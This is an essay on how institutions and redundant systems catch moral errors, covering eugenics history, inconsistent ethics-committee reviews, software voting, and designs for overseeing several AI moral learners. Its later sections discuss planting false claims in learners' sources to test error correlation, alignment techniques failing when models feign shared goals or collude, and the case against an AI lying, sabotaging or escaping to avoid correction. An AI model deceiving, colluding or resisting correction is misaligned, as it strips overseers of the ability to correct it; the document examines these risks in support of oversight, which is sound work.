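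In an online discussion of *Institutions, Beliefs and Ethics*, the philosopher Stephen Kershnar objected that Buchanan had not shown that closer attention to institutions would have prevented the error. Scholars who gave dangerous ideas extra scrutiny would first have to decide which ideas were dangerous, and they could get that wrong too. Another participant, Phil Reed, doubted Buchanan's account of the eugenicists' reasoning. He argued that overriding rights because of an emergency still puts welfare first, and that the talk of emergency may have been a rationalisation.

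The history only partly supports Buchanan. False claims about Carrie Buck and her family were central to her case, and reached the Supreme Court through people the judges trusted. But the 1913 editorial rejected sterilisation even though it accepted the claims about heredity, and Utah's legislators kept the policy after giving up the genetic argument. Buchanan could reply that Utah had replaced one poorly tested belief with another, about who would make a fit parent. That is plausible, though it raises Reed's question of whether the belief led to the policy or was an excuse for it.

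### Williams on undiscovered moral catastrophes

Williams (2015) argues in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* that present-day Western societies are probably committing some great wrong without knowing it. He defines a moral catastrophe as serious, large-scale wrongdoing for which many members of society share responsibility.

Williams argues first from history. Almost every past society approved of practices that now seem appalling, and many of the people involved sincerely believed they were doing right. The Romans considered themselves civilised because they had abolished human sacrifice, but they kept slaves and crucified people. Williams concludes that people today probably have serious blind spots too, since they have much the same grounds for confidence as earlier generations had.

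He also argues that a society can go wrong in many ways. It may be mistaken about animals, prisons, foreign poverty or its duties to future generations, among other things. Suppose someone is 95% confident that each of fifteen practices is not a catastrophe. If the risks are independent, the chance that none of them is a catastrophe is 0.95¹⁵, or about 46%.

That figure depends on how the risks are related. If one common cause made a society either right about all fifteen practices or wrong about all of them, the chance of no catastrophe would be 95%, though a failure would be far worse. If no two of the errors could occur together, the chance would be only 25%. Williams points out that some errors exclude each other, such as punishing criminals too harshly and too leniently. He also thinks a full list would have many more than fifteen entries, so he regards 46% as too optimistic.

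The main objection to the argument from history is that people now know about slavery and eugenics, and may have learned enough from such errors to escape the pattern. Williams accepts that some generation may eventually get everything right, but he thinks it naive to assume that the present one has. The first generation to succeed would most likely have parents who were right about nearly everything, but his own parents grew up when people took racial segregation for granted.

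The eugenics case weakens the objection, because the United States of 1927 had elected legislatures, research universities and courts that could strike down laws, and the supporters of sterilisation thought of themselves as modern and scientific. But the case also exposes a weakness in the argument from history, because societies copy beliefs from one another, as American states copied Laughlin's law. A long list of societies with the same blind spot may therefore contain only a few independent examples. Williams can still point to many different blind spots, but the evidence is weaker than it would be if each society had formed its beliefs independently.

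Because nobody knows which practice is the catastrophe, Williams recommends faster moral and scientific inquiry and laws that are easier to change. For instance, legislatures could add sunset clauses, under which a law lapses unless they renew it. This would force them to reconsider old policies but would not ensure that they did so well. Utah's legislators reopened their sterilisation law in 1961, after its original justification had failed, and made the law easier to use.

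## Ethics committees that review the same study separately

A research ethics committee decides whether researchers may carry out a study on people. It reads their plan, called a protocol, and weighs the risks to participants, the likely benefits and how the researchers will ask for consent. *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review* (Trace and Kolstoe, 2017) reports that a committee in England has up to eighteen members, both experts and lay people, and considers about six studies at a monthly four-hour meeting. It can approve or reject a study, but it usually asks for changes first.

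Americans call these committees institutional review boards. The country has about 2,300 of them, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023). Check's *Literature Review* (2021) cites Jerry Menikoff's explanation of why they came to duplicate each other's work. The government designed the system decades ago, when most studies took place at one institution, and each institution had to obtain a board's approval. As studies spread to dozens of hospitals, dozens of boards reviewed the same protocol.

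This created a natural experiment in which separate groups answered the same moral question. The committees were more independent than the legislatures that copied each other's sterilisation laws, but they all relied on the researchers' description of the study. If that description left out a risk, every committee could miss it.

### One trial and twelve committees

About one in twenty very premature babies develops necrotising enterocolitis, a gut disease that kills about a third of those who get it. Some doctors stop milk feeds during blood transfusions because they fear that feeding increases the risk, while others think it is more dangerous to stop. *Research ethics committee decision-making in relation to an efficient neonatal trial* (Gale, Hyde and Modi, 2016) describes a trial that would assign babies to one practice or the other at random. Parents would receive a two-page explanation,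 and their baby would join the trial unless they objected (opt-out consent).

The researchers sent the same application to twelve British committees. The committees had volunteered for a test of consistency, but their members did not know which application was the test. Nine approved the trial, and three rejected it because of opt-out consent.

The committees' published responses to opt-out consent varied widely. Four committees raised no concern, and three asked only for better records of the parents' decision. One asked for a justification and accepted it. Another said opt-out consent seemed unethical but changed its mind after the researchers supplied more evidence. One of the three committees that rejected the trial called the arrangement "recruitment without consent".

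Ten committees also objected to a sentence suggesting that babies might be safer in the trial than outside it, and nine of them accepted milder wording. Most of the disagreement was therefore about parents' right to choose freely rather than about paperwork.

It is harder to decide which committees were right. Doctors already choose between the two practices without asking parents, so the trial would have given parents more say than usual. But staff would usually approach parents within a day of the baby's admission, when silence may be weak evidence of agreement. Gale and colleagues think the three committees gave too little weight to the parents who helped design the trial, but as the applicants, they had an interest in the outcome.

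A British study with several sites normally goes to only one committee. Under that system, this trial would have had a one-in-four chance of rejection, and nobody would have learned that other committees would have disagreed. None of the twelve committees objected to using electronic patient records. They may all have been right, or they may all have overlooked the same problem.

### Many concerns, few in common

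Trace and Kolstoe analysed two further exercises in which English committees reviewed identical applications. In one exercise the application was for a trial of Chinese herbal medicine for urinary infections, and in the other it was for a study of boxes meant to make it safer for parents to sleep beside a newborn.

| Study | Committees | Rejections | Chance that two random committees differ |
|---|---|---|---|
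| Premature babies | 12 | 3 | 41% |
| Herbal medicine | 15 | 6 | 51% |
| Sleep boxes | 20 | 5 | 39% |

The committees in the last two exercises knew they were taking part in an exercise and could not question the researchers, so some might have approved the studies if they had been able to talk to them. Every committee that did not reject a study asked for changes.

The committees' reasons varied more than their decisions. The herbal medicine committees raised 130 different themes, only eight of which came up in at least half the committees. These eight included the danger that an infection might get worse without proper treatment. Most of the others were administrative, such as clarifications to the information sheet. For the sleep boxes, 19 of the 20 committees discussed the safe use of the box, but 12 also commented on matters such as typing errors and grammar.

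Trace and Kolstoe scored each committee by the share of its themes that were common. The scores averaged 23% for the herbal medicine study, 35% for the sleep box study and 32% for the premature baby study. This is a reasonable measure of consistency but a poor measure of quality, because a committee's score would fall if it were the only one to notice a deadly side effect.

Kästner, Behre and colleagues (2015), in *Clinical Research in Vulnerable Populations*, counted requested changes more directly. They submitted two protocols, one for genetic screening of children and one for a stroke treatment, to a total of 35 German and Austrian committees. No committee objected to either study. The changes they requested to the consent documents were:

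| Subject of the change | Number |
|---|---|
| Wording or layout | 25 |
| Data protection, consent procedure or storage of samples | 23 |
| Other information about the study | 15 |
| Risks of the procedure | 2 |

At least 25 of the 65 changes thus concerned participants' rights or safety, and the same number concerned only presentation. Four committees suggested changes to a protocol, but none of these led to an amendment. The committees were not fully independent. A committee at the coordinating hospital had approved each study before the others saw it, and four of the later reviews simply accepted an earlier decision.

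American boards have sometimes asked for more. In an asthma trial that Kästner and colleagues cite, 91% of boards wanted changes to the consent form and 43% wanted changes to the protocol.

### Error, local difference or noise

When committees disagree, one of them may have found a real fault. They may also have good local reasons to differ, such as a state law or an unusual group of patients. Or the disagreement may be noise, caused by things that should not affect the answer, such as which members attended or what the chair happened to notice.

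Local reasons explain some of the variation between countries. *How do 66 European institutional review boards approve one protocol* reports that 14 countries classed a study of brain injuries as purely observational, while four others classed at least part of it as an intervention. Such reasons are a less convincing explanation when the committees share a legal system. *Variation in local institutional review board evaluations* (Thompson, Kass and colleagues, 2011) describes a patient-safety study that one American board exempted from review, while another required a full committee review and verbal consent from patients and operating-room staff. The twelve British committees also worked under common national rules and assessed the same trial for the whole country.

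That leaves error and noise, which are hard to separate without an agreed correct answer. Sending a protocol to the same committee twice, with different members present, would give an estimate of the noise. Neither Gale and colleagues nor Trace and Kolstoe did this. Even consistent disagreement would not prove that anyone was mistaken, because pluralists would accept more than one answer to some of these questions.

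Noise can also be useful. Suppose each committee has time to notice only some of a study's problems, and has a 30% chance of noticing a particular serious one. If five committees search independently, the chance that at least one notices it is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. The committees' lists would overlap very little, as they did in the herbal medicine exercise, but somebody would have to collect them and pick out the serious problem from more than a hundred minor ones.

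### Applications with deliberate flaws

In 1982 Jerry Goldman and Martin Katz reported a test in which 22 American university review boards reviewed the same three protocols, each deliberately given serious ethical problems, a flawed scientific design and an incomplete consent form. According to the National Academies' *Selected Studies of IRB Operations*, a substantial number of boards approved the flawed designs. Most objected to the consent forms, but they did not consistently identify the same defects.

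These boards disagreed about flaws that the researchers had deliberately planted, so at least some of the variation was error. But the chair of one board disputed whether reviewers were responsible for judging scientific design. If that chair was right, approving a badly designed study was not always a failure by the board's own standard. The objection does not apply to boards that missed defects in the consent forms.

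In 2009 the US Government Accountability Office reported a test in which it asked review boards to approve a trial of an invented medical device for women recovering from surgery. The device matched several official examples of significant risk, and the application falsely stated that regulators had already cleared it. One board approved the trial without checking the claim and described the device as "probably very safe". Two others rejected the trial on safety grounds.

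GAO's investigators approached only three boards, and Applied Clinical Trials' *IRB Found Coasting Through* reports that they chose those with the lightest paperwork. The test is therefore weak evidence about the average board. It does show how much the outcome depends on the rule for combining the boards' answers. A majority vote of the three would have rejected the trial, and comparing their answers would have flagged the disagreement. But a company that needs only one approval can try another board after a rejection.

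If each board independently has a one-in-three chance of approving a dangerous study, a company that tries three boards has about a 70% chance (1 − (2/3)³) of getting at least one approval. Extra boards therefore make the outcome worse when one approval is enough. The same would happen with moral learners if an operator could keep asking different ones until one gave permission.

Researchers can also resubmit in good faith, as Gale and colleagues recommend when a committee rejects a well-justified study. If their own trial had gone to a second committee after a first rejection, the chance of both rejecting it would have been about 5%. Resubmission would be helpful if the objections to opt-out consent were mistaken, but it would also let researchers bypass a minority that was right to object.

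### The American move to a single review

The main arguments for a single review are that separate reviews cost more and cause delay. Check summarises a trial of a treatment for Parkinson's disease in which 37 hospitals used their own boards. The consent forms averaged 5.2 local changes per site, about three-quarters of which inserted the institution's standard language. The forms became longer and harder to read, and the boards made no substantive changes to the protocol. The reviews cost $107,544 in fees and labour.

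Research staff who used a central board for cancer trials got decisions about 34 days sooner than those who used local boards, and each initial review cost $717 less. Supporters of central review also argued that local boards lacked time and expertise. *A Central Institutional Review Board for Multi-Institutional Trials* (2002) cites a government finding that boards had to "review too much, too quickly, with too little expertise".

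Menikoff argued that repeated reviews could even weaken protection by spreading responsibility. Each board might assume another had examined the difficult points. Suppose a board working alone would catch a serious flaw 80% of the time, but three boards relying on one another would each catch it only 40% of the time. The chance that at least one catches it is 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%, so three reviews would protect participants slightly less than one would.

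Opponents worried that a distant board would not understand local conditions. *Implementation of single IRB review for multisite human subjects research* (Green, Goodman and colleagues, 2023) gives examples of what can go wrong. A central board may approve something that breaks a state's law, or treat a procedure as standard care when doctors at one of the hospitals seldom use it. According to Check, some boards also told researchers that commercial central boards might have conflicts of interest.

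The US National Institutes of Health announced a single-review requirement in 2016 and, from January 2018, applied it to most of the multi-site studies it funds. A similar rule took effect in January 2020 for most multi-site research funded by federal agencies. The Food and Drug Administration's *Institutional Review Boards; Cooperative Research* (2022) proposed extending single review to the trials the agency regulates, including privately funded ones. In June 2026, BioCentury's *Tracking FDA’s TrialBlazer reforms* (2026) reported that a single board for multi-site industry trials would still require formal rulemaking. That December, CTTI's *New State Of Brief Explores the Future of IRB Review* (2026) described the expansion as only a possibility.

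### What single review changed

The new rules removed less duplication than their supporters expected. Green and colleagues report on a workshop where people from 47 organisations discussed the policy. Most hospitals still required researchers to submit the study internally, and some repeated nearly the whole ethics review. Hospitals had legitimate reasons to examine the study, since they remained responsible for the welfare of the people enrolled and had to check staff, equipment and local law. But research teams now had to coordinate between the central board and every hospital. For low-risk studies, which a local board could often approve in under two weeks, workshop attendees thought this could take more work than separate reviews.

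The dispute over delays in ethics review is unresolved. Min-Fu Tsan argues that single review eliminated the delays caused by multiple boards. In *Responses to Commentaries on “Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It”*, Pearce (2026) replies that having a rule does not show that it worked. He cites a multi-site study in which central approval came a median of 216 days after the first planning call, but that interval may include the researchers' own preparation, so it is not a fair measure of the board's speed. His better evidence is a project that cut a board's turnaround from 63 days to 18.8, which suggests that boards can avoid much of the delay without giving up review.

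There is much less evidence about how well participants are protected. *Key lessons and strategies for implementing single IRB review*, which describes the experience of a national clinical trials network, criticises evaluations for measuring only efficiency and neglecting the full cost of single review. *Pediatric specific challenges of the single institutional review board mandate* finds little data on the benefits of single review. In 2023, GAO called on federal agencies to examine how well boards protect participants, and found that one agency aimed for only three or four routine inspections a year. Without a measure of protection, nobody can tell whether the move to single review removed only useless reviews or also some that would have caught a serious fault.

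### Paying for the investigation

The old American system repeated reviews without making good use of their disagreements. Each board ruled only on its own site, so a board that spotted a danger could protect its own patients, but its warning might never reach the other hospitals. Researchers in India see a similar gap. *Ethics review of multi-centre trials in India* reports a survey in which 82% of ethics committee members thought a committee that approves a study should share its decision with the committees at other sites, while only 31% wanted to keep separate reviews at every site.

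Settling a dispute takes more work than sharing answers. To answer the committees' questions about the trial for premature babies, Gale and colleagues wrote a median of 941 words per committee, and 5,227 in one case. Their replies resolved some disagreements. The committee that first thought opt-out consent unethical accepted it after reading the evidence, whereas another discussed the same issue and still rejected the trial. The exchange helped to distinguish an objection based on missing information from one based on principle.

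An organisation that runs several moral learners would face the same bill. A second learner may cost little to run, as a second program now does, but a person must still investigate when the answers differ. The share of one learner's errors that the organisation corrects is

share corrected = share flagged × share of flags investigated × share settled correctly

Suppose a hospital asks two learners the same 10,000 questions and they disagree on 4,000, about as often as the ethics committees did. These disagreements include 90% of the first learner's errors. An ethicist needs an hour to examine each disagreement and settles 80% of them correctly. She has 500 hours, so she can examine one disagreement in eight. If she picks them at random, the hospital corrects 0.9 × 0.125 × 0.8, or 9%, of the first learner's errors.

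If less noisy learners disagreed on only 500 questions and still flagged 90% of the errors, she could correct 72% in the same 500 hours. The hospital could also reduce the disagreements to 500 by training both learners on the same judgments, but the second learner would then flag fewer of the first one's errors.

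## Proposals for running several moral learners with a human check

An ethicist with 500 hours can't examine 4,000 disagreements. The operator of several moral learners therefore has to decide in advance how different to make them, which disagreements to send to a person, and what the system should do in the meantime. Aircraft and railway engineers faced similar decisions decades ago, and some of their reasoning applies here.

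### Building the learners and keeping them apart

The operator first builds learners that differ in their evidence, their starting theory and their rule for revising it. For the care home, the operator might build these three:

| | Evidence | Starting theory | Rule of revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner A | Accident records, statements from nurses and relatives | Prevent harm | Adjust principles and judgments until they agree |
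| Learner B | Residents' statements and complaints | Do not restrict people without their consent | Adjust principles only, and keep every firm judgment |
| Learner C | Court rulings and inspectors' reports | None | Follow the closest precedent |

All three learners will probably make mistakes. Learner A may overlook what residents know, learner B may underrate dangers that residents don't foresee, and learner C will repeat the courts' mistakes. The design works to the extent that the learners make mistakes on different questions.

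The operator then keeps the learners apart by having different teams choose their evidence and by preventing each learner from seeing the others' answers. Each learner also stores its first judgments, because later revision can remove contradictions that would have exposed an error. The operator can also compare a learner with a stored copy of itself to see how far its values have drifted, though this doesn't show whether they were wrong to begin with.

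For each question, the operator compares the learners' verdicts, reasons and ratings of how close the case was. Comparing reasons requires a common format, which may make the learners more alike. Bishop describes this problem in software, where versions of a program sometimes need agreed points for comparing intermediate results, and these points restrict how programmers can design the versions. If every learner must give its reasons under the headings of harm, consent and cost, all three might leave out a consideration such as humiliation.

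When the answers differ, someone investigates and corrects the fault. In the stricter N-version projects that Bishop reviews, the coordinator sent every correction to the specification to all the teams, which removed many ambiguities early. Sharing every correction is riskier with moral learners. If a reviewer rules wrongly and the operator trains all three learners on the ruling, they will agree on the mistake from then on. It would be safer to send all the learners only clarifications of ambiguous instructions, and to correct other faults only in the learner that has them.

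### How a moral parliament differs

A moral parliament also combines several moral views, but within a single procedure. Ouwerx, Forster and Ragoler take the idea from the philosopher Toby Ord, who proposed it for people who are unsure which moral theory is right. Imaginary delegates represent the theories, bargain and vote. The delegates believe that an option with 30% of the votes has a 30% chance of winning, so even a large majority has a reason to compromise.

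In the automated version, language models act as delegates for theories such as utilitarianism, deontology (which judges acts by duties and rules) and virtue ethics (which asks what a person of good character would do). Each delegate writes an answer, and the other delegates take turns to modify it. Every delegate then scores every final answer from 0 to 1. The winner is the answer with the highest total

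S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃

where s is a delegate's score and w is the weight that the designer gives to its theory. In the care home, the scores might be:

| | Utilitarian (0.5) | Deontologist (0.3) | Virtue ethicist (0.2) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lock the doors | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.54 |
| Leave them unlocked | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.49 |
| Unlock them and fit alarms | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.75 |

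The parliament finds a compromise that all three delegates can accept, which is an advantage over choosing one theory. But the delegates may all rely on one model's factual assumptions. If those include the false assumption that people with dementia don't mind locked doors, all three may score the locks too highly. The total also hides dissent, because the deontologist's score of 0.1 for locking the doors lowers the total but doesn't alert anyone.

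Ouwerx and colleagues tested only the scoring stage. They gave three chatbots 40 human-scored examples and asked them to score 20 more answers. The chatbots' errors were 57.3% lower than in a baseline test. But the baseline used no examples and asked for a single score, so the examples may account for much of the improvement.

A parliament could still signal a possible error if the operator watched the spread of the scores as well as the total. Disagreement among philosophical positions already helped Lee and colleagues find revealing dilemmas, so a parliament might serve as a first check that needs few resources, or as one learner among several.

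### Vote, stop or refer

A system can respond to disagreement by stopping. Knight and Leveson explain that the Airbus A310's flap and slat control system continuously compares the outputs of two programs and disconnects after a fixed delay if they differ by more than a set amount. The crew can fly and land safely without the system, so it doesn't need to determine which program is wrong. The Gothenburg railway used the same approach when it turned its signals red, because a stopped train is usually safe.

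Where stopping is safe, it can be more reliable than voting and require fewer versions. Bishop compares a pair of programs that stops on any disagreement with three programs that vote. Suppose that each program has a probability p of containing no faults, and assume pessimistically that all faulty programs fail in the same way. The trio is unsafe if at least two of its programs are faulty, and the pair only if both are:

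P(trio unsafe) = 1 − p²(3 − 2p)

P(pair unsafe) = (1 − p)²

If p is 0.9, these probabilities are 2.8% and 1%. The pair is safer because it stops whenever a faulty program disagrees with a correct one.

Referring disagreements to people seems to combine the advantages of both methods, but the reviewers have to be very accurate. Take the earlier example of three learners that are each wrong on 1% of yes-or-no questions, with a tenth of those errors shared. For each million questions, the results would be:

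| Response to disagreement | Wrong answers | Questions that wait |
|---|---|---|
| Vote | 1,240 | 0 |
| Stop | 1,000 | 26,800 |
| Refer to reviewers who are wrong on 5% | 2,340 | 26,800 |
| Refer to reviewers who are wrong on 0.5% | 1,134 | 26,800 |

When these learners disagree, the majority is right more than 99% of the time, so a reviewer who is right 95% of the time makes the results worse. Referral is more useful when the learners are less reliable. If each were independently wrong on 20% of questions, the majority would be wrong in a fifth of disagreements, and the same reviewer would greatly improve the results. An operator should therefore use questions with known answers to measure how often the majority is right in disputed cases before deciding to overrule it.

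Voting has another weakness when decisions depend on one another. Suppose the care home must decide whether to lock the doors, hire a night attendant and fit alarms. Learner A recommends only locks, learner B only an attendant and learner C only alarms. Each measure loses by two votes to one, so the home adopts none of them, although every learner recommended one. Residents can then wander at night unnoticed. Bishop describes a similar problem in railway signalling, where the programs have to agree on a consistent set of outputs and voting on each output separately is not enough. The operator should have the learners vote on complete policies instead.

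Votes can also hide faults during testing. In one project that Bishop reviews, the researchers examined all three programs whenever any two differed, and found 31 of 33 known faults. Two other experiments counted a fault as detected only if a majority vote exposed it, and found 18 of 27 faults and 123 of 270. The programs differed between studies, so the voting rule may explain only part of the gap. But if two programs make the same mistake, they will outvote a correct third one, and a tester who trusts the vote will blame the wrong program.

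### When stopping does harm

The first Ariane 5 rocket exploded on 4 June 1996, about 40 seconds after its flight sequence began. ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996) reports that both of its inertial reference systems, which track the rocket's position and movement, had failed. The rocket carried two so that a backup could take over if the active system failed. According to BTW Media, the backup failed first and the active system failed about 0.05 seconds later, for the same reason.

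The two units ran identical software, which engineers had carried over from the Ariane 4 with few changes. The duplication protected the rocket against a broken component but not against a design mistake, which both units shared. Fitting ten such units would not have prevented the accident, and running ten copies of one moral learner would not protect an organisation against a mistake in that learner's design.

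The Ariane failure also shows that shutting a system down can be dangerous. An airliner's crew can take over from a disconnected flap system, but nobody could take over from the rocket's guidance. ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations* advises that no sensor should stop sending "best-effort data". For an AI that makes public decisions, the equivalent would be to keep giving its best answer, mark it as disputed and let another part of the system determine how much to rely on it.

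Public decisions resemble the rocket more than the railway, because people can suffer while an office does nothing. Suppose that an AI handles claims for emergency rent payments of £500, and its learners disagree about 60 claims that will take three weeks to review. If stopping means withholding payment, some people who are entitled to the money may lose their homes. If stopping means paying provisionally, the office may give money to people who aren't entitled to it. Let q be the chance that a disputed claim is valid, L the harm to a valid claimant who has to wait, and C the loss from paying an invalid one. Paying provisionally is better if

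q × L > (1 − q) × C

If 40% of disputed claims are valid and an invalid payment loses the full £500, the office should pay if waiting would do more than £750 worth of harm to a valid claimant. But someone has to judge how bad it is to lose a home. The learners may disagree about the claims because they disagree about how bad that loss is, so people have to choose the safe default in advance.

The usual default is to leave things as they are, which favours whoever benefits from current practice. If the care home already locks its doors, a system that stops on disagreement will keep them locked, and the residents' objection will raise an alarm but change nothing. A better default would be an easily reversible option that avoids the worst outcome on each side. The home could unlock the doors and pay for a night attendant until the review ends.

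An operator could also copy the A310's threshold and delay. The learners could answer a disputed question again in different words, and the system would stop or refer the case only if wide disagreement remained. This would filter out some noise, but in an emergency even a short delay might be too long.

### Forcing the learners to differ

Each of these responses depends on the learners disagreeing when one of them is wrong, so the operator has to decide which differences between them are worth including. In *A discussion of practices for enhancing diversity in software designs*, Littlewood and Strigini (2000) advised British nuclear companies on this kind of choice. They distinguished between decisions that designers control, such as using two programming languages, and the effects of those decisions on shared failures, which designers seldom know in advance. They found no statistical evidence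 for ranking such decisions. Experiments would be expensive, and a method that worked for one system might not work for the next.

They advise separating the development teams first and then adding every measure that is cheap and has no obvious drawback. They expect the most benefit from differences in what the versions are meant to do and how they do it. Those differences tend to produce further differences in the code, whereas changing the programming language does not correct a misunderstood requirement.

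If the same holds for moral learners, changing a model's architecture (its internal design) should help less than changing the evidence or the moral theory. Studies by Kim and colleagues and by Christian and colleagues broadly support this. Models with different architectures still shared many errors, and base models that differ in their values also differ in their training data.

Each form of diversity has a cost:

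- **Separate corpora.** Each learner sees less evidence. An estimate of the share of people who approve of locked doors has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points with 300 statements and 10 points with 100.
- **Separate moral traditions.** One learner might study Buddhist ethics and another Catholic moral theology. Each may repeat the errors of its tradition, and both traditions may share errors that are common to most human societies.
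- **Separate annotators.** The operator has to recruit and pay several groups. A learner trained only by relatives will probably be less accurate on questions that residents understand better.
- **Separate architectures.** The operator can't use the best model for every learner, and developing another model from scratch is expensive.

A learner's lower accuracy does less damage when the operator compares answers than when the operator counts votes. Suppose that learner A is wrong on 100 of 10,000 yes-or-no questions. A second learner built by the same method is also wrong on 100, including nine that A gets wrong. The two disagree on 182 questions, and comparing their answers flags 91 of A's errors. If the second learner is instead a very different one that is wrong on 300 questions but shares only three of A's errors, the comparison flags 97 of A's errors and the number of disagreements rises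 to 394. The less accurate learner helps catch six more of A's errors, but reviewers have more than twice as many disagreements to check.

### Planting errors to measure independence

An operator who has paid for diversity needs to know whether it worked. Bishop describes a way to measure it, from a follow-up to a project in which teams in England, Norway and Finland each wrote software to shut down a nuclear reactor. The researchers took real faults from early versions of the programs and modified the programs so that they could switch each fault on separately. They then measured how often every pair of faults made two programs fail together, and calculated

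D = P(both fail) / (P(first fails) × P(second fails))

D is 1 if the failures are independent, above 1 if they coincide more often than independent failures would, and below 1 if they coincide less often. The results ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative dependence, well beyond what chance could explain.

A similar test for moral learners could use false evidence. The operator would copy the learners and add 200 false claims to the sources the copies read, such as an invented study reporting that residents quickly forget being locked in. Suppose one learner adopts 40 of the claims and another adopts 30, with 18 in common. If they adopted claims independently, they would share about six (200 × 0.2 × 0.15), so D is 3. To test whether the alarm works, the operator could also plant a claim in only one learner's sources and check whether the comparison flags the cases the claim affects.

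Choosing the errors is the difficult part, because an operator who invents false claims can include only errors that somebody has thought of. The reactor researchers used mistakes that programmers had made. Real mistakes from the learners' own development would similarly make a better test than invented ones. For instance, the operator could restore the filter that excluded frightened residents and see which other learners still objected to the locks. Even then, the operator would learn little about a misconception that neither they nor the learners had noticed.

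### Seven alignment techniques with overlapping weaknesses

AI developers already combine several safety methods in the hope that one will work where another fails. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, examined how far such methods share weaknesses. In their example, ten techniques each fail 10% of the time. All ten would fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures were independent, but 10% of the time if their failures were perfectly correlated.

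Dung and Mai compared seven techniques. One is RLHF, described earlier, and the others are:

- **RLAIF**, in which an AI guided by written principles supplies feedback in place of some human raters
- **weak-to-strong generalisation**, in which a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model
- **debate**, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge
- **representation engineering**, in which researchers alter the internal activity linked to traits such as dishonesty
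- **Scientist AI**, a proposed system that would explain and predict but not pursue goals
- **iterated amplification**, in which a person divides hard tasks among weaker AI systems and uses the results to train a stronger one

They then judged which of seven conditions could make each technique fail:

| Condition | Techniques that may fail | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Developers will not accept the cost of safety | Scientist AI, amplification | Debate |
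| AI becomes extremely capable or improves suddenly | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Models pretend early in training to share human goals | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | |
| AI systems collude | RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Training on one narrow bad behaviour spreads to others | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| Checking an answer is not much easier than producing it | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | |
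| Good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations | All except Scientist AI | |

RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation, the three techniques that are cheap and fit current training methods, share five weaknesses. Three moral learners, one trained by each technique, would look diverse, but any of these weaknesses could make them fail together. Debate and representation engineering share only the last weakness in the table, so Dung and Mai recommend research on combining them. Scientist AI and amplification have the fewest weaknesses, but competing companies may be unwilling to pay for them.

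These are judgments based on published research, not measured failure rates. Some are open to dispute even within the paper. Dung and Mai discuss deception and collusion as risks for amplification but rule out both in their summary, and they describe very capable AI as a danger for Scientist AI but mark the point as unclear. Two techniques judged to share a weakness may also fail in different cases. The analysis is most useful as a list of possible shared weaknesses that an operator can test for with planted errors.

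### Can redundancy make self-correction reliable?

Supporters of redundancy can argue that a set of diverse learners could correct itself well enough with little human help. Ouwerx and colleagues come close to this view when they argue that an automated parliament could evaluate an AI's actions almost instantly, and so restrain a dangerous system faster and more cheaply than a human panel could. Engineering gives the argument some support because, as Bishop points out, no version has to be perfect as long as different versions have dissimilar faults. Agreement between learners that began from different theories and evidence should also count for more than one learner's agreement with itself.

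Judging by Bishop's figures, this optimism is most justified when the learners are already good, because redundancy then helps most. If each program has a 50% chance of being free of faults, a voting trio is no safer than a single program. At 90% the trio has about a third of the single program's risk, and at 99% about a thirtieth. Engineers can estimate the chance of a fault from tests against known answers, but operators of moral learners have few such answers.

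There is also a conflict between independence and discussion. Agreement within a human group carries weight partly because its members have heard one another's objections, which learners that never communicate haven't done. The operator could have the learners record their verdicts separately, exchange arguments and then answer again. This would preserve the independence of the first verdicts, and the second would show which disagreements remain after discussion. Neither step would expose an error that all the learners share.

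### Keeping the human power to amend

Askell and Carlsmith hold that humans must keep the power to correct an AI's values, at least for now. In Anthropic's constitution, they ask Claude to generally prioritize "broad safety" over its other ethical values. Broad safety means not undermining legitimate human oversight. They want this priority to hold even if Claude is confident that it is right, because flawed training could have produced that confidence.

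Their main argument compares four cases:

| | The AI accepts correction | The AI resists correction |
|---|---|---|
| Good values | Little is lost | Things may go well, but by luck |
| Bad values | People can prevent a disaster | The result could be catastrophic |

Since nobody can yet verify which row describes a given model, accepting correction sacrifices little and could prevent a great deal of harm. This argument applies to self-endorsed errors. A learner that has approved its own mistake will see no reason to change, so a rule that permitted correction only with the learner's agreement would fail when correction mattered most.

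Askell and Carlsmith allow Claude to object openly and to refuse to take part in projects it finds morally abhorrent, as a conscientious objector would, but it may not lie, sabotage work or try to escape to avoid correction. Allowing these refusals makes errors harder to detect. If a model had to follow every legitimate instruction, any refusal would be a clear warning, whereas a refusal on moral grounds may come from good values or bad ones. Askell and Carlsmith accept this because, in their view, a fully obedient AI would be only as good as the people who control it. They also concede that they may come to regret some of the restrictions and that their whole approach may be mistaken.

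OpenAI's Model Spec now contains a similar principle. The October 2026 revision added a rule that models should cooperate when people monitor, correct or stop them, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定 5つの価値で組み替え、人による停止・修正への協力明記* (2026). Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the revision also updated the chain of command, which determines whose instructions prevail. OpenAI sets the outer limits, developers direct their applications within those limits, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. Mowshowitz considers the new document similar to the old one in philosophy and practice.

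Under both documents, the company that wrote the values makes the final decision on correcting them. Its staff may notice when a model departs from the text, but they are less likely to notice a mistake in the text that reflects their own assumptions. Outsiders would be a more independent check if they had real power. Lawfare asks whether outside examiners of Claude's constitution will have any authority to amend it. Mowshowitz, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, argues that it is far too early to make the document difficult to change. Keeping it easy to change would help Anthropic correct mistakes quickly, but would also let it introduce new ones just as quickly. An operator could allow any of several outside bodies to demand a review but require more than one of them to approve a change.

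### Reviewers who consult the same models

The case for human correction is strongest if people fail differently from AI systems. People have experiences that models lack, such as being ill, frightened or locked in a room. But they will be a less independent check if they form their views with help from the models they are supposed to correct.

Research from 2025 and 2026 gives some reason for concern, though much of it is indirect. Kilov and colleagues warned about AI-written survey answers. An operator who receives such answers has paid for human judgments and got a model's, but the answers don't show that the participants had adopted the model's views. A reviewer who follows a chatbot's advice could also bring the chatbot's bias towards inaction, which Cheung and colleagues measured, into the human check.

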